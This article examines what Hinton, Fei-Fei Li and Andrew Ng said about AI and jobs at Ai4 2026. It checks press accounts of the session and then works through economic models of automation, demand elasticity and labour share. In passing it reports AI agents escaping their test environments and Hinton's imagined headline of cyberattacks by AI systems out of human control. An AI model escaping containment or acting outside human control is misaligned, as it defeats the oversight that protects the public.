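# Is fear a bigger threat to jobs than AI? What Hinton, Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng said at Ai4 2026, and the evidence

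## What Hinton, Li and Ng said at Ai4 on 5 August 2026

Artificial intelligence (AI) software can draft letters, write computer code, search legal documents and answer customers' questions, office work that only people could do until a few years ago. Economists, employers and AI researchers disagree about how this will affect employment. Some expect large job losses, while others think AI will mostly change what people do at work. Some of the second group add that alarm about job losses is itself harmful, because it discourages people from learning new skills and pushes governments towards bad laws. On 5 August 2026, three of the best-known AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng, argued over these questions before an audience in Las Vegas. One news report of the session was headlined "AI godfathers say fear is biggest threat to jobs".

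Much of the argument depends on the difference between a job and a task. A task is one of the activities that make up a job, such as drafting a letter or calming a patient. Automation means that a machine does a task that a person used to do, while augmentation means that a machine helps a person do a task faster or better. According to the Pakistani news channel SAMAA TV, Hinton described on stage a caseworker at a health service who used to spend about half an hour writing a reply to each complaint. Now an AI system writes the first draft, and she reads and corrects it in minutes. This is automation if drafting counts as a task of its own, but augmentation if the task is answering the complaint. Under either description, we can't tell whether the health service will keep employing as many caseworkers.

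### The session and its speakers

Ai4 is a yearly trade conference on AI, and its 2026 edition ran from 4 to 6 August at the Venetian in Las Vegas. Agile Brand Guide's *AI4 2026 Sets New Records With 50% Attendance Growth* (2026), a reprint of the organisers' press release, puts attendance at more than 12,000, up from 8,000 the year before. The organisers called the session with Hinton, Li and Ng "The Architects of Intelligence: A Historic Convergence". Enterprise DNA titled its preview "Hinton vs. Ng", which turned out to be the more accurate description. Yun-Hee Kim of The Washington Post moderated.

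Hinton is a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, the kind of software, loosely modelled on brain cells, that underlies current AI systems. According to Fortune, he quit Google in 2023 to speak more freely about AI's risks, and he has warned about them ever since. He was most recently alarmed by AI agents that escaped their test environments, Egan (2026) reported for CNN in *Godfather of AI*.

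Li created ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures that researchers used in the 2010s to train and compare image-recognition programs. She is a professor at Stanford University and a founding co-director of its Human-Centered AI Institute. According to Stanford Sustainability Forum's *Fei-Fei Li* (2026), she was a vice president at Google and chief scientist for AI at its cloud business in 2017 and 2018, and she now runs World Labs, a company she co-founded to build AI that can work with three-dimensional space.

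Ng co-founded Google Brain, Google's early neural-network research group, in 2011. He later co-founded Coursera, which sells online courses, and founded DeepLearning.AI, which teaches people to build and use AI. Amazon, one of the largest sellers of computing power for AI, appointed him to its board in 2024. He and Hinton disagreed on stage about how much of Google Brain was Ng's doing. According to WAV Group's *AI Legends*, an account written for the property business, Hinton interrupted to say that Ng had talked with the Google engineer Jeff Dean, worked on the project one day a week and later left. Ng disputed this and recalled the hat Hinton wore when he turned up in those early days.

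These positions matter when weighing what the three said. Ng advised worried workers to learn new skills, and two of his companies sell that kind of training. Li runs an AI business and would lose if the public turned against the technology. Hinton no longer works for an AI company, but he has long been a public critic, which gives him little reason to say that things are going well. None of this makes them wrong, but it is a reason to ask for evidence beyond their word, and they offered rather little of it about jobs.

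### The report behind the headline

SAMAA TV published its story on the day of the session. It reported in its opening sentence that "four" prominent researchers used a keynote "on Thursday" to argue that fear is a bigger threat to jobs than automation, and said that within five to six years AI could help the world announce the end of illiteracy.

The reported day and number of researchers are wrong. 5 August was a Wednesday. The Current's *AI pioneers are split on the technology’s risk to jobs* also places the keynote on Wednesday, and SAMAA TV itself calls it a second-day keynote at a conference that opened on a Tuesday. The panel had three researchers, and the count of four seems to include the moderator. Such mistakes are common in hurried reporting and would hardly matter if the substance held up.

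The joint position is a more serious problem, because the other accounts describe an argument. The Current, which writes for the advertising industry, found "starkly different perspectives" on stage and thought the contrast was sharpest on the future of work. *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026), the fullest account, written for the magazine R&D World, reports that Li and Ng worried about extreme rhetoric while Hinton defended the worriers. Kenneth Washington wrote in the magazine US Black Engineer that the discussion was "not a consensus". WAV Group quotes Hinton as saying, "It should be clear by now that we don't all agree." The list of press coverage on Ai4's website includes SAMAA TV's headline, but also one in which the pioneers "Clash Over Jobs, Fear And Who Controls The Future" and another in which they "Disagreed About Everything".

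The other accounts don't quote any of the three as saying that fear threatens jobs more than automation does, either. The nearest is WAV Group's paraphrase of Ng. He acknowledged security risks and possible disruption to jobs, but his "bigger worry" was that exaggerated predictions of catastrophe would discourage people from learning AI, lead politicians to regulate poorly and convince workers that their future was already decided. That is close to the headline, but it is one speaker's view in a reporter's words. The harm it describes is to learning, law-making and morale, and would affect jobs only indirectly.

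SAMAA TV also attributes to the whole panel the view that AI has adversely affected only about 1.5% of jobs, and that jobs have become more secure and more numerous since generative AI spread. The figure seems to come from a remark that Buntz attributes to Ng alone. Ng said he had heard from a chief executive about a survey in which AI had replaced 1.4% of the people laid off, which is a share of people who lost their jobs, not of all jobs. Buntz also reports Ng saying that he sees many new jobs "in software, and in other sectors", but no one reports Hinton saying anything similar.

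SAMAA TV quotes Hinton as saying that companies developing AI have "a huge vested interest" in telling people that "there's no chance it will go well" and that "it won't cause much unemployment". The first part is odd, because a company that sells AI has no obvious reason to tell its customers that AI cannot go well. Hinton may have said, or meant to say, that companies deny any chance of its going badly, and a small slip in speech or typing could have reversed the meaning. No other account carries the line, so this is a guess. The part about unemployment makes sense as quoted, but it conflicts with the story around it, since Hinton was accusing companies of playing down job losses while supposedly believing that the fear of job losses is the real danger. Ng makes the opposite complaint about the same companies, that they exaggerate AI's dangers to shut out competitors, and VentureBeat was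 already reporting his quarrel with Hinton over this in 2023.

No recording or transcript of the session seems to be public, so Hinton's exact words can't be confirmed. Kim's publication, Washington Post Intelligence, ran an item that Ai4 lists as "The WPI Conversation: What AI's pioneers see coming next", but only its title appears to be publicly available. The record therefore rests on press accounts and write-ups by audience members, and their quotations do not always match. Washington quotes Li as saying that increased productivity "does not automatically produce shared prosperity". Chase, in *The Human Context Advantage*, a post on the blog of the software company Vespa.ai, quotes her as saying that it "does not translate to shared prosperity", which is slightly bleaker. It is safest to treat the quotations as close to what the speakers said, but not as their exact words.

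### Hinton: people are right to worry

Every account except SAMAA TV's gives much the same version of Hinton's view on jobs. Buntz quotes him as saying, "I think people are right to worry about jobs." His example was paralegals, who do research and prepare documents for lawyers. He said that work "is more or less disappearing" because AI does it better than people do. This was his only claim about the present that anyone could check on the spot, and Buntz did. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects flat employment for paralegals through 2034, though it does name AI as an influence on the occupation. Flat employment over a decade is well short of disappearance, so either the forecast underestimates the decline or Hinton overstated it.

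He thought AI would affect some jobs differently from others. According to The Current, he said that if AI makes doctors and nurses more efficient, people will simply use more health care, but demand for what call centres do is less "elastic", so a more productive call centre is likely to need fewer workers. This may be why SAMAA TV reported him as saying that AI changes jobs and does not eliminate them. He does think that about some jobs, mainly those in health care, and the caseworker in his story worked for a health service.

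In the longer run, Hinton expects many jobs to "go the way of ditch diggers" after the arrival of the backhoe, a mechanical digger. Ditch diggers could find other work because offices and services were hiring. Hinton worries that once AI can do routine intellectual labour as well, the jobs that displaced workers used to move into will also be at risk, leaving them, in Chase's summary, with no obvious next place to go. WAV Group adds that new jobs may well appear, but the people who lost the old ones may lack the skills to do them.

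The backhoe did not cause lasting mass unemployment, as Hinton's own account of where the workers went shows. His analogy therefore supports his conclusion only if AI, unlike earlier machines, leaves no kind of work to move to. He believes it will. He told the audience that AI would be smarter than people "at everything" within "the next few to 20 years", and then added "probably less". If he is right, the comparison with the ditch diggers understates the threat to jobs, but if he is wrong, or right only much later, people may keep moving into other work for a long time yet.

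In an earlier conversation that Fortune reported, Hinton said he did not expect new jobs to come anywhere near the number lost, but also that predictions, including his own, deserved heavy scepticism. He compared making predictions to driving in fog, saying that we can see clearly for a year or two but have no idea what will happen in ten years.

### Ng: the story has outrun the facts

"Companies are laying off people, yes," Ng said, according to Buntz. But he thinks AI is the true cause of very few of the layoffs, and that the wider story about its effect on jobs "gets blown out of proportion".

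Ng instead sees jobs getting broader. Software developers used to specialise in one part of a program, such as the screens a customer uses or the database behind them. With AI taking over routine coding, Ng said, a developer can look after much more of the product and spends more time on design and coordination. Even so, he said, "we cannot find enough skilled engineers." He described the same change in marketing, apparently from his own businesses: "We're not laying off marketing coordinators." They use AI for routine work and become what he calls full-cycle marketers, with a broader range of duties. Chase notes that Ng has argued this in public before, joking that an "AI jobapalooza" is coming, not a "jobpocalypse".

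These are an employer's impressions of two occupations in a part of the economy that has been adopting AI enthusiastically. They show that augmentation happens, but not how common it is. A firm where each developer now does the work of several may also eventually want fewer developers, even if it doesn't today.

Ng also said he expects people to stay useful because they have what he calls the context advantage. Someone who has worked in a business for years knows its customers, its habits and much that nobody has written down. AI lacks this knowledge. As evidence, Ng said that when he uses AI for brainstorming, it produces one or two decent ideas among several ridiculous ones, and he can tell at once which are which. He saw no plausible way for AI to close that gap "for many decades".

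Here Ng and Hinton contradict each other directly. AI cannot both be smarter than people at everything within 20 years and lack, for many decades, the context that people bring to their work. Anyone judging which man is right about jobs in 2040 has to take a view on this. Most of their other claims don't conflict, because Ng's were largely about the present and Hinton's largely about the years ahead, and AI may have eliminated few jobs so far and still eliminate many later.

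Ng thinks fear of AI mostly harms the young. A high-school student had told him that she grew depressed while using ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and wondered why she should bother learning to write when it already wrote so well. Another student emailed him to ask which university subject would still be relevant in three years. He said that talk of how clever AI is "sends demotivating messages". These are only two students, and only the second, who was discouraged by a forecast, is plainly a case of fear spread by rhetoric. The first was discouraged by what she saw the software do.

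### Li: jobs are made of tasks

Li agreed with Ng about the rhetoric but was more guarded about the outcome. She said that whenever AI and jobs come up in the same sentence, people silently supply the word "replace", and she blamed Silicon Valley for celebrating automation without nuance. Every job she could think of, she said, consists of many tasks. She had spent a lot of time in hospitals looking after her elderly parents and had seen how complicated a nurse's work is. AI that helped with patients' charts or checked medicine orders would be "an incredible help" to a nurse, who would still have the rest of the nursing to do.

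In Chase's fuller version of the argument, AI automates some of the tasks in a job, leaves others alone, and frees time for still others by speeding up the tedious parts. As a result, some jobs change, some new ones appear, and some disappear. Summaries that present Li as an optimist make it easy to overlook the lost jobs. Washington reports that she wants a "soft landing", by which she meant education, training for workers and investment in the communities that stand to lose most. That implies she expects some disruption. Her remark about productivity and shared prosperity is also relevant, because a firm that produces more with the same staff has more to share out, but whether the staff get any of it depends on what the firm and the government decide.

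Li's case against fear was practical. "Fear does not help people learn," she said, and it does not help policymakers make rational policy either. She wanted to bring "science, not science fiction" back to the debate, and she thought that taking away people's agency, their sense that they can still act for themselves, "makes the problem worse". Someone can believe that many people will lose their jobs and still think that frightening them is a poor way to prepare them. Li's talk of a soft landing suggests she thinks something similar.

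The Current found that all three agreed on only one subject, education, which each thought would decide whether AI benefits society. Hinton hoped for AI tutors. He said that a child with a tutor learns about twice as fast as one in a classroom, and that an AI tutor could follow each child's interests. Ng wanted Silicon Valley to "accelerate human development" alongside AI development. Li thought that even the best teacher and the best book achieve little with a learner who has lost the motivation to learn, and that the message students now hear, that AI can do the work for them, destroys that motivation.

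### A headline from the future

Near the end, Kim asked the panel what AI headline the world might wake up to in five or six years. Li's answer, the source of the claim about illiteracy, was that "we have a chance", in five years, of a headline in which "with AI as a tool, the world announces the eradication of illiteracy". WAV Group reported more briefly that she hoped AI could help achieve this.

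Li alone expressed this hope, in reply to an invitation to imagine something. SAMAA TV's first sentence presented it as a statement by the whole panel. The question set the five-year limit, and neither account records any reason Li gave for thinking that would be enough time, or how she would judge that illiteracy had ended. Her wording is careful in describing AI as "a tool" for the world to use in eradicating illiteracy. The hope is still very large, and it sits oddly with her remarks on motivation, since an adult who has never learned to read will need more motivation than most students do.

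Ng, who years ago called AI the new electricity, said he hoped AI would become so ordinary that people stopped talking about it. The headlines would then be about cures for cancers, cleaner water, safer food and better health care.

Hinton offered two possible headlines. One was about enormous productivity gains and something close to abundance. The other was about something going badly wrong, such as devastating cyberattacks by AI systems out of human control or unemployment high enough to cause social disruption. He did not say the bad outcome was coming, but argued that people should do everything they can to get the good one.

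### The claims to test

Evidence can support or undermine four of the speakers' claims. The first is Ng's, that AI has eliminated few jobs so far, which surveys and employment records can test. The second is Hinton's, that AI will eliminate many jobs, especially in routine office work. No record can confirm that yet, but economic theory, workplace experiments and early figures for occupations exposed to AI can make it more or less likely.

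SAMAA TV's headline claims that fear does more harm than automation. The claim is worth testing even if nobody on stage put it in those words, because Ng came close to it and many people believe it. Testing it requires evidence about people whom fear has kept from studying, changing trades or using AI at work, evidence about people whose work machines have taken over, and a way to compare what each group has lost.

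Li said AI could help end illiteracy in about five years. Whether this is plausible depends on how many people cannot read today, how fast that number has been falling without AI, and whether anyone has yet used AI to teach people to read.

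## When automating tasks removes jobs and when it does not

At Ai4, Li argued that jobs are made of many tasks, and Hinton argued that demand would grow with efficiency in health care but not in call centres. Economists have built models around both ideas, and together these models show why a technology that lets one person do the work of five can leave an industry with a fifth of its workers or with more than it had before.

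### Why losing a task may not mean losing the job

Economists often estimate AI's effect on an occupation by its exposure, which is the share of its tasks that current AI could do or speed up. An exposure of 80% doesn't mean that 80% of the jobs will go. As the economist Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the usual calculation assumes that automating one task has no effect on the value of the others, but in most jobs it does. For example, an online shop has little use for a program whose payment page doesn't work, however good the rest of the code is.

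Imas draws on a model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb that calculates a worker's output by multiplying together the quality of each of her tasks. Economists call this an O-ring model, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Suppose a worker divides her day equally among five tasks and does each at a quality of 1. If a machine takes over one task, she can spend 25% more time on each of the other four, and if quality rises in proportion to time, each reaches 1.25. Multiplying those four gives about 2.44, so her output improves as long as the machine does its task at least 41% as well as she did.

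That threshold looks too generous, because spending 25% more time checking a medicine order won't make a nurse's check 25% better. Still, the model gives a reason for Li's hope that AI help with patients' charts would make nurses more useful.

Whether automation removes a job also depends on how many tasks the job has. Imas imagines a firm that must spend $10 million to automate one task. If the worker has 19 other tasks, the firm still has to pay her afterwards, but if this is her only remaining task, the firm saves her whole wage. He therefore worries more about truck drivers and warehouse workers than about management consultants, even though consultants are more exposed to AI. A reader commenting on his essay infers that someone whose job has many tasks may become steadily more valuable as AI takes over those tasks, then abruptly lose the job when AI can do the last one. If so, the growing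 responsibilities of Ng's developers and marketers don't show that their jobs are safe.

Other economists, Garicano, Jin Li and Wu (2026), distinguish jobs that are "weak" bundles of tasks, from which a firm can cheaply detach a task, from "strong" ones, from which it can't. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* gives the example of reading a scan, which is hard to detach from the rest of a radiologist's work. Booking a flight was easy to detach from a travel agent's work. According to Garicano's essay *The task is not the job*, published in Silicon Continent, employment of travel agents in the United States is more than 60% below its dot-com peak. Those who stayed moved on to planning elaborate trips, and their average weekly earnings rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025.

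The same essay gives some reason to doubt Hinton's use of call centres as the clear example of doomed work. Wu spent time at a large customer-service firm in Hangzhou that has used its own specialised AI model for two years. The firm still needs people, mainly to notice what customers don't say outright and to keep bad calls from ending up on social media. Nobody can predict which routine calls will turn delicate, and a senior manager told Wu that constantly switching between AI and human agents would cost too much. But this is only one firm, and a firm can still need people while employing far fewer of them.

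The effect on jobs also depends on which tasks a machine takes. Harford (2025), in *Whose job is safe from AI?*, recounts research by David Autor and Neil Thompson on accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Computers took over the sums, tables and hunting for discrepancies that used to fill much of the working day in both jobs, so the two would have had similar exposure scores. Yet accounting clerks' wages rose and inventory clerks' wages fell. Autor and Thompson argue that computers left accounting clerks with the harder part of their job and inventory clerks with the easier part, which more people could do.

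### The elasticity rule

Even if every worker keeps a useful role, the number of workers employed depends on how much customers buy. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) explains this with a model simple enough to work by hand.

Suppose each worker in an industry produces A units. If labour is the only cost, and competition forces firms to pass savings on to customers, the price of a unit is the wage divided by A. If customers buy D units at that price, the industry needs L = D/A workers. A rise in A reduces the labour needed for each unit, which lowers employment, but it also makes each unit cheaper, so people buy more, which raises employment.

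Which effect is larger depends on the elasticity of demand, e, the percentage by which the amount bought rises when the price falls by one percent. If e is the same at every price, a productivity gain of A times multiplies sales by A^e. Dividing by A gives the change in employment:

jobs after ÷ jobs before = A^(e − 1)

If AI makes every worker in an industry five times as productive, the price of its product falls to a fifth of what it was.

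| Elasticity of demand (e) | Amount people buy | Jobs left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 20% |
| 0.3 | 1.6 times as much | 32% |
| 1 | 5 times as much | 100% |
| 1.5 | 11.2 times as much | 224% |

Employment grows only if e is above 1. The size of A affects how many jobs an industry gains or loses, but not whether it gains or loses them. Where demand is elastic enough and AI doesn't replace people completely, faster improvement in AI leads to faster hiring, so Bessen rejects the common view that AI is dangerous to jobs because it improves so fast. Hinton and Ng could agree entirely about what AI can do and still disagree about jobs if they expect different responses from customers.

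Elasticity also changes over time. Bessen estimated that it fell in three American industries: from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton cloth, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. He calls these estimates very rough, but they fit what happened to the workers. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton rose nearly thirtyfold while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills hired more workers. Later, productivity kept rising, but people already had most of the cloth they wanted. The number of production workers making broadwoven fabrics fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, partly because of foreign competition.

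In Bessen's explanation, people buy what is most important to them first. Someone who can barely afford cloth buys one set of clothes, and when the price drops she buys a second set and perhaps some curtains. Once she has curtains in every room, a further drop in price makes little difference to how much cloth she buys.

Hinton's optimism about health care depends on this point being a long way off. In a 2025 interview he said there is "almost no limit to how much healthcare people can absorb". That may be true, but demand for cloth could have seemed just as unlimited to a mill owner in 1810. Bessen lists health among the services where demand may be highly elastic today but might not stay so if AI cuts costs quickly.

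### When the rule fails

The rule depends on several assumptions, and most of the likely departures from them are bad for workers.

If labour is half of an industry's costs, and the rest goes on buildings, materials and energy, then making workers five times as productive lowers the price to 60% of what it was, not 20%. With an elasticity of 1.5, people buy about 2.2 times as much. Since each worker produces five times as much, the industry needs only 43% of its former workforce, whereas the simple rule gives more than twice as many jobs. Employment would hold steady only if the elasticity were above 3, and fees for the AI would raise that threshold further. Hospitals spend heavily on things other than staff, so demand for their care may need to be very elastic to count as "elastic" in Hinton's sense.

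Firms may also keep the savings as profit. If an employer with little competition leaves its prices alone, customers have no reason to buy more, and a fivefold productivity gain removes four jobs in five whatever the elasticity. In health care the link between price and demand is weaker still, because patients often pay only part of the price or nothing, and their care depends on insurers, budgets and waiting lists. A health service that makes its doctors more efficient can treat more people, as Hinton expects, but it can also spend less.

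Extra demand helps workers only if people do the extra work. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) treats this as a separate condition, with employment in an occupation growing when demand is elastic and the technology is also a poor substitute for human labour. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI systems compete with people for positions. At an elasticity of 1.5, which is above Bessen's threshold, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points. At 4 it rose by 0.7 points, and at 8 the rise was indistinguishable from zero. AI did about a third of the work in every case, but when firms could grow enough, it filled new positions and people kept theirs. At the lowest elasticity, reduced hiring accounted for more of the lost jobs than layoffs did. These results come from a simulation, not a real economy, but they suggest that an elasticity somewhat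 above 1 does not protect workers much.

If AI can do the whole job, elasticity no longer matters, because the firm needs no workers for that job however much it sells. Bessen thought this would be rare for the next decade or two, partly because it had been rare before. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, he found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. He also reasoned that the AI of the time failed "miserably" at many tasks people perform, which was fair when he wrote it but is a much weaker reason now.

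The rule describes an industry, and a single firm can do much better than its industry. A company that adopts AI early and cuts its prices can take customers from its rivals, so it may need all its staff even while the industry needs fewer. Even if Ng is right that his businesses are not laying off marketing coordinators, that is little evidence about marketing coordinators elsewhere.

### Hinton's caseworker

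Hinton's story about the woman who answers complaints to a health service shows how much such details matter. SAMAA TV presented the time she saved by using AI as evidence that AI changes jobs rather than eliminating them.

Hinton had told the story with a different ending in June 2025. In an interview with the podcaster Steven Bartlett, transcribed by Singju Post, he said that the woman was his niece and that a letter which used to take her 25 minutes now took five. She could therefore answer five times as many letters, he said, and "that means they need five times fewer of her". He contrasted her work with health care, where greater efficiency would mean more treatment, and added, "But most jobs, I think, are not like that." He therefore counted his niece's job among the vulnerable ones, even though she worked for a health service. He may have softened the story by August 2026, but he told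 the same Ai4 audience that people were right to worry about their jobs. SAMAA TV more likely left out his conclusion or misunderstood it.

His arithmetic is right only if she does nothing but answer letters and the number of complaints stays the same. Suppose instead that letters take up only part of her time and the rest of her work is unaffected. If s is the share of her time that letters used to take, and c is the factor by which complaints increase, the service needs (1 − s) + s × c/5 times as many caseworkers as before. For every 100 it used to employ, it now needs:

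| Share of time spent on letters | Complaints unchanged | Complaints double | Complaints rise fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| 50% | 60 | 70 | 100 |
| 20% | 84 | 88 | 100 |

Hinton's "five times fewer" is the top left figure. If his niece spends half her day on the phone or investigating what went wrong, the service can do without 40 caseworkers in 100 rather than 80. That is still a large loss, and describing the job as "changed" would conceal it.

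Complaints could well rise. In England, Healthwatch (2025), which represents patients, found that only 9% of people who had experienced poor care from the National Health Service made a formal complaint, while 56% did nothing. In 2014, 39% told a similar survey that they had complained. A return to that level would multiply complaints by more than four, enough to save most of the caseworkers' jobs even if they did nothing but write letters. But Healthwatch says people don't complain because public confidence is low, and helping patients write a letter with AI won't persuade them that anyone will act on it.

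But AI is already making more work for people who answer complaints. British public bodies are struggling with letters that take minutes to generate and far longer to check, according to Guardian reporting summarised in 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026). An association of local-government lawyers said most complaints had become ten times as long, with the longest running to about 200 pages. The GMB union, which represents staff in MPs' offices, said caseloads in some of them had at least doubled. *‘Please complain in your own words’ rather than relying on AI* (Pye, 2026) reports that family doctors' local committees now warn patients that AI can add false details and irrelevant laws, so a practice may have to phone the patient to find out what happened. Complaints to the UK's Property Ombudsman were more than 50% higher in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2024, according to *Property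 complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026), though new housing law and greater awareness of rights also contributed.

If complaints to the niece's employer doubled, and each took her ten minutes to answer because it was longer and less reliable, the service would need 80 caseworkers for every 100 it had before, even if they only wrote letters. The elasticity rule doesn't apply here, because complaints rise when AI makes it easier to complain, not when replies take less work to write. The extra work may also protect jobs only temporarily, since Wiltshire's council is considering using AI to summarise long emails and draft first replies.

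### New tasks, and the ditch diggers

All of this concerns people who stay in the same line of work, but those who have to leave it may find other work, including work that does not exist yet. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe two opposing effects of technology: displacement, when machines take over tasks that people used to do, and reinstatement, when new tasks appear that people do better than machines. Long-run employment depends on the balance between the two.

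Reinstatement has been very large in the past. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate by Autor and colleagues that roughly 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. Among professionals, the share was 74%. A new title isn't always a new kind of work, and the estimate doesn't measure how the people who lost the old jobs fared, but it makes it hard to believe that the number of tasks in an economy is fixed.

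New work also takes years to appear. Esposito and Zhang, who both work at the AI company micro1, tracked American employment as computers spread. By 1998, firms founded before 1978 had shed 5.7 million jobs, while newer firms employed nearly 46 million people, 42% of everyone on a payroll. Job titles added during the 1980s accounted for only 3.8% of work in 1990, but those added during the 1990s accounted for 11.4% in 2000, more than two decades after the first mass-market personal computers. An established firm can use AI to cut costs at once, whereas a new firm must first build a product and find customers. Early figures on AI may therefore show the losses but leave out many of the gains. In Esposito and Zhang's model, the damage also depends on how quickly AI improves. A sudden jump in its efficiency would cut paid hours by 4.6%, but the same gain spread over seven years would cut them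 by only about a quarter of a percent, and they would recover after about seven years.

Hinton thinks this history no longer applies. He told Bartlett that when cash machines arrived, many bank tellers kept their jobs and got more interesting work. He expects AI to be more like the machines that took over ditch digging. He asked what new jobs AI would create if it could do "all mundane human intellectual labor". He said people would then have to be very skilled to have a job that AI couldn't do.

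This is a serious objection, because reinstatement only works if people have an advantage in the new tasks. A backhoe can dig but can't do office work, so it couldn't fill the new office jobs. A system that can learn most kinds of office work might learn the new kinds as soon as they appear.

But people may have a comparative advantage in a task even when a machine does it better, because computing power is limited and is best used where it produces the most value. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a firm gives a task to AI only if the computing power, together with the human time spent checking the result, costs less than a person doing the task alone. Work therefore remains for people as long as AI is expensive enough. However, AI's price also limits what that work pays. If AI can do an hour's bookkeeping for $5, including the checking, no employer will keep paying a bookkeeper $25 for it.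 Hinton's warning is more convincing if it means that displaced workers will find no well-paid work than if it means they will find no work at all.

Some work may also stay with people because customers want a person to do it. Imas, whose argument Silicon Continent summarises, expects spending to move towards teaching, care, hospitality, craft and live performance as AI makes other things cheap. He and Graelin Mandel found in an experiment that the extra amount people would pay for an exclusive object halved when a machine had made it. Jobs of this kind don't depend on AI being bad at anything, so they could survive even if AI becomes better than people at everything, as Hinton expects. Garicano doubts that they could employ the millions who now work in offices. He expects many of those workers to stay in offices, in jobs where someone has to settle conflicts between colleagues and take the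 blame when a decision goes wrong. An AI system can't yet take the blame as a manager can, by being sacked or held liable in court.

Hinton's objection also assumes rapid change, because it matters less if people have decades to adapt. The computer scientist Narayanan (2026) argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no laboratory breakthrough will suddenly put everyone out of work. He accepts that AI could be as transformative as the industrial revolution and that future jobs will be radically different. But he expects AI to amplify what people can do, so he thinks this is the best time to build skills, which is close to Ng's advice. He makes an exception for a future break with past patterns, such as AI systems that improve themselves, and that exception covers much of what Hinton fears.

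### How long will people know more than AI?

Ng replied to Hinton that people have a context advantage and that AI would not catch up "for many decades". Buntz reports that this advantage is built up over decades of conversations and experience.

*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, a theory paper on how firms divide tasks among workers, supports part of this. Splitting a task between two people saves the more expert one time, but the person who takes over has to reconstruct what the first one did. Automation tends to split a job up when the machine has a standard interface that anyone can operate, but it can widen the job when operating the machine requires context that the current worker has. Ng's "full-cycle marketers" fit the second case.

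The claim about "many decades" is harder to defend. Much of what Ng calls context is written down in emails, customer records, minutes and program code, and AI can use it once someone gives it access. Chase agreed with Ng that people have the advantage, but she also described the lack of context as an infrastructure problem that her employer's software solves by feeding company data to AI models. She has a product to sell, but if she is even partly right, businesses are paying for software to remove the advantage Ng describes.

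Software is the hardest case for Ng's argument, because a program's code records much of what a newcomer would need to know about it. By 2026, developers had quickly adopted coding agents, AI systems that carry out many-step programming work on their own, for everyday use. In July, Narayanan told an audience of AI researchers that their community was the first to face the question of how to adapt, because AI was advancing so rapidly in software engineering and AI research. Ng's evidence came from brainstorming, where he may have told the system little of what he knows, so it doesn't show how well an agent works when it can read a company's files.

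AI can't find unwritten knowledge by searching a company's files. Garicano points out that people in an organisation often keep what they know to themselves because sharing it would weaken their bargaining position. The Hangzhou firm still needs people who can hear what a customer leaves unsaid, which also supports Ng's view, at least for now. But two years at one firm can't support a forecast about many decades, and nobody at Ai4 offered evidence that could. It is safer to conclude that AI is closing the gap quickly in work that leaves a written record and much more slowly in work that doesn't.

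Even if Ng is right that context protects a role, it doesn't protect everyone in that role. Hinton told Bartlett that a person with an AI assistant might do work that used to take ten people. That person could be indispensable because of her context, and the other nine could still lose their jobs. If productivity rises tenfold and the elasticity is 0.3, about 20% of the jobs remain under the rule.

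The argument is also least reassuring for young people, the group Ng most wanted to comfort. "You know more than the AI does," he said, calling this an important message for them. But the context he described takes decades to build, mostly at work, and a 22-year-old applying for a first job has very little of it. If employers use AI for the simple tasks they once gave to beginners, young people will have fewer chances to acquire that context.

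### Korinek: what happens to workers' share of income

People can have jobs without getting a good share of what the economy produces. In a later talk at Ai4, Anton Korinek, an economist on leave from the University of Virginia who recently joined the AI company Anthropic, said that economic growth will speed up "if labor suddenly becomes reproducible", according to The Current. He also warned that labour's share of the economy would probably fall, because human labour would be less scarce.

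He uses "reproducible" to mean that a firm could get more labour the way it gets more of any other product, by paying someone to make it. Today a firm that wants another accountant has to hire one from a limited number of people, and that scarcity keeps accountants' pay higher. If the firm could rent computing power to do the same work, accountants would be competing with something that factories can produce in ever larger quantities. More of the income would go to whoever owned the chips, data centres and AI models.

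Workers' pay can rise even as their share of income falls. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income and workers receive 60. If AI doubles production and workers then receive 80, their share has dropped from 60% to 40%, but they have a third more to spend. If they receive only 50, they are worse off even though production has doubled. Korinek's argument is consistent with either outcome. Which one happens depends partly on how much work only people can do, and he expected such work to be mainly in governance, oversight and dealing with other people. It also depends on who owns the AI and on what governments tax. Li's remark that productivity does not automatically produce shared prosperity therefore applies to people who keep their jobs as well as to those who lose them.

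## What workplace experiments show

Applying the elasticity rule requires a figure for how much more each worker produces with AI. The fivefold gain in Hinton's story about his niece came from one person doing one task. Researchers have measured larger groups in several of the occupations the panel argued about, and they usually find gains between zero and 30%. Most of the studies tested AI systems less capable than today's.

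In a randomized trial, researchers randomly choose who gets the AI tool, so a later difference between the groups is probably due to the tool. In a staggered rollout, a company gives the tool to some staff before others, and researchers compare the two groups in the meantime. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), laboratory experiments are better at isolating how AI helps, while workplace experiments are a better guide to what happens in ordinary jobs.

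### Customer support

Hinton chose call centres as his example of work where AI is likely to cut jobs. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond published the best-known study of such work in 2025. It covers one of the first companies to give customer-support staff an assistant based on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which the company introduced in phases. In the Hoover Institution's recording *Productivity Gains And Labor Pains* (2026), Brynjolfsson said that productivity rose by about 14% within a few months and that staff with the assistant were less likely to quit. The newest workers and those who had been performing poorly gained 30 to 40%, while the longest-serving fifth of staff gained almost nothing.

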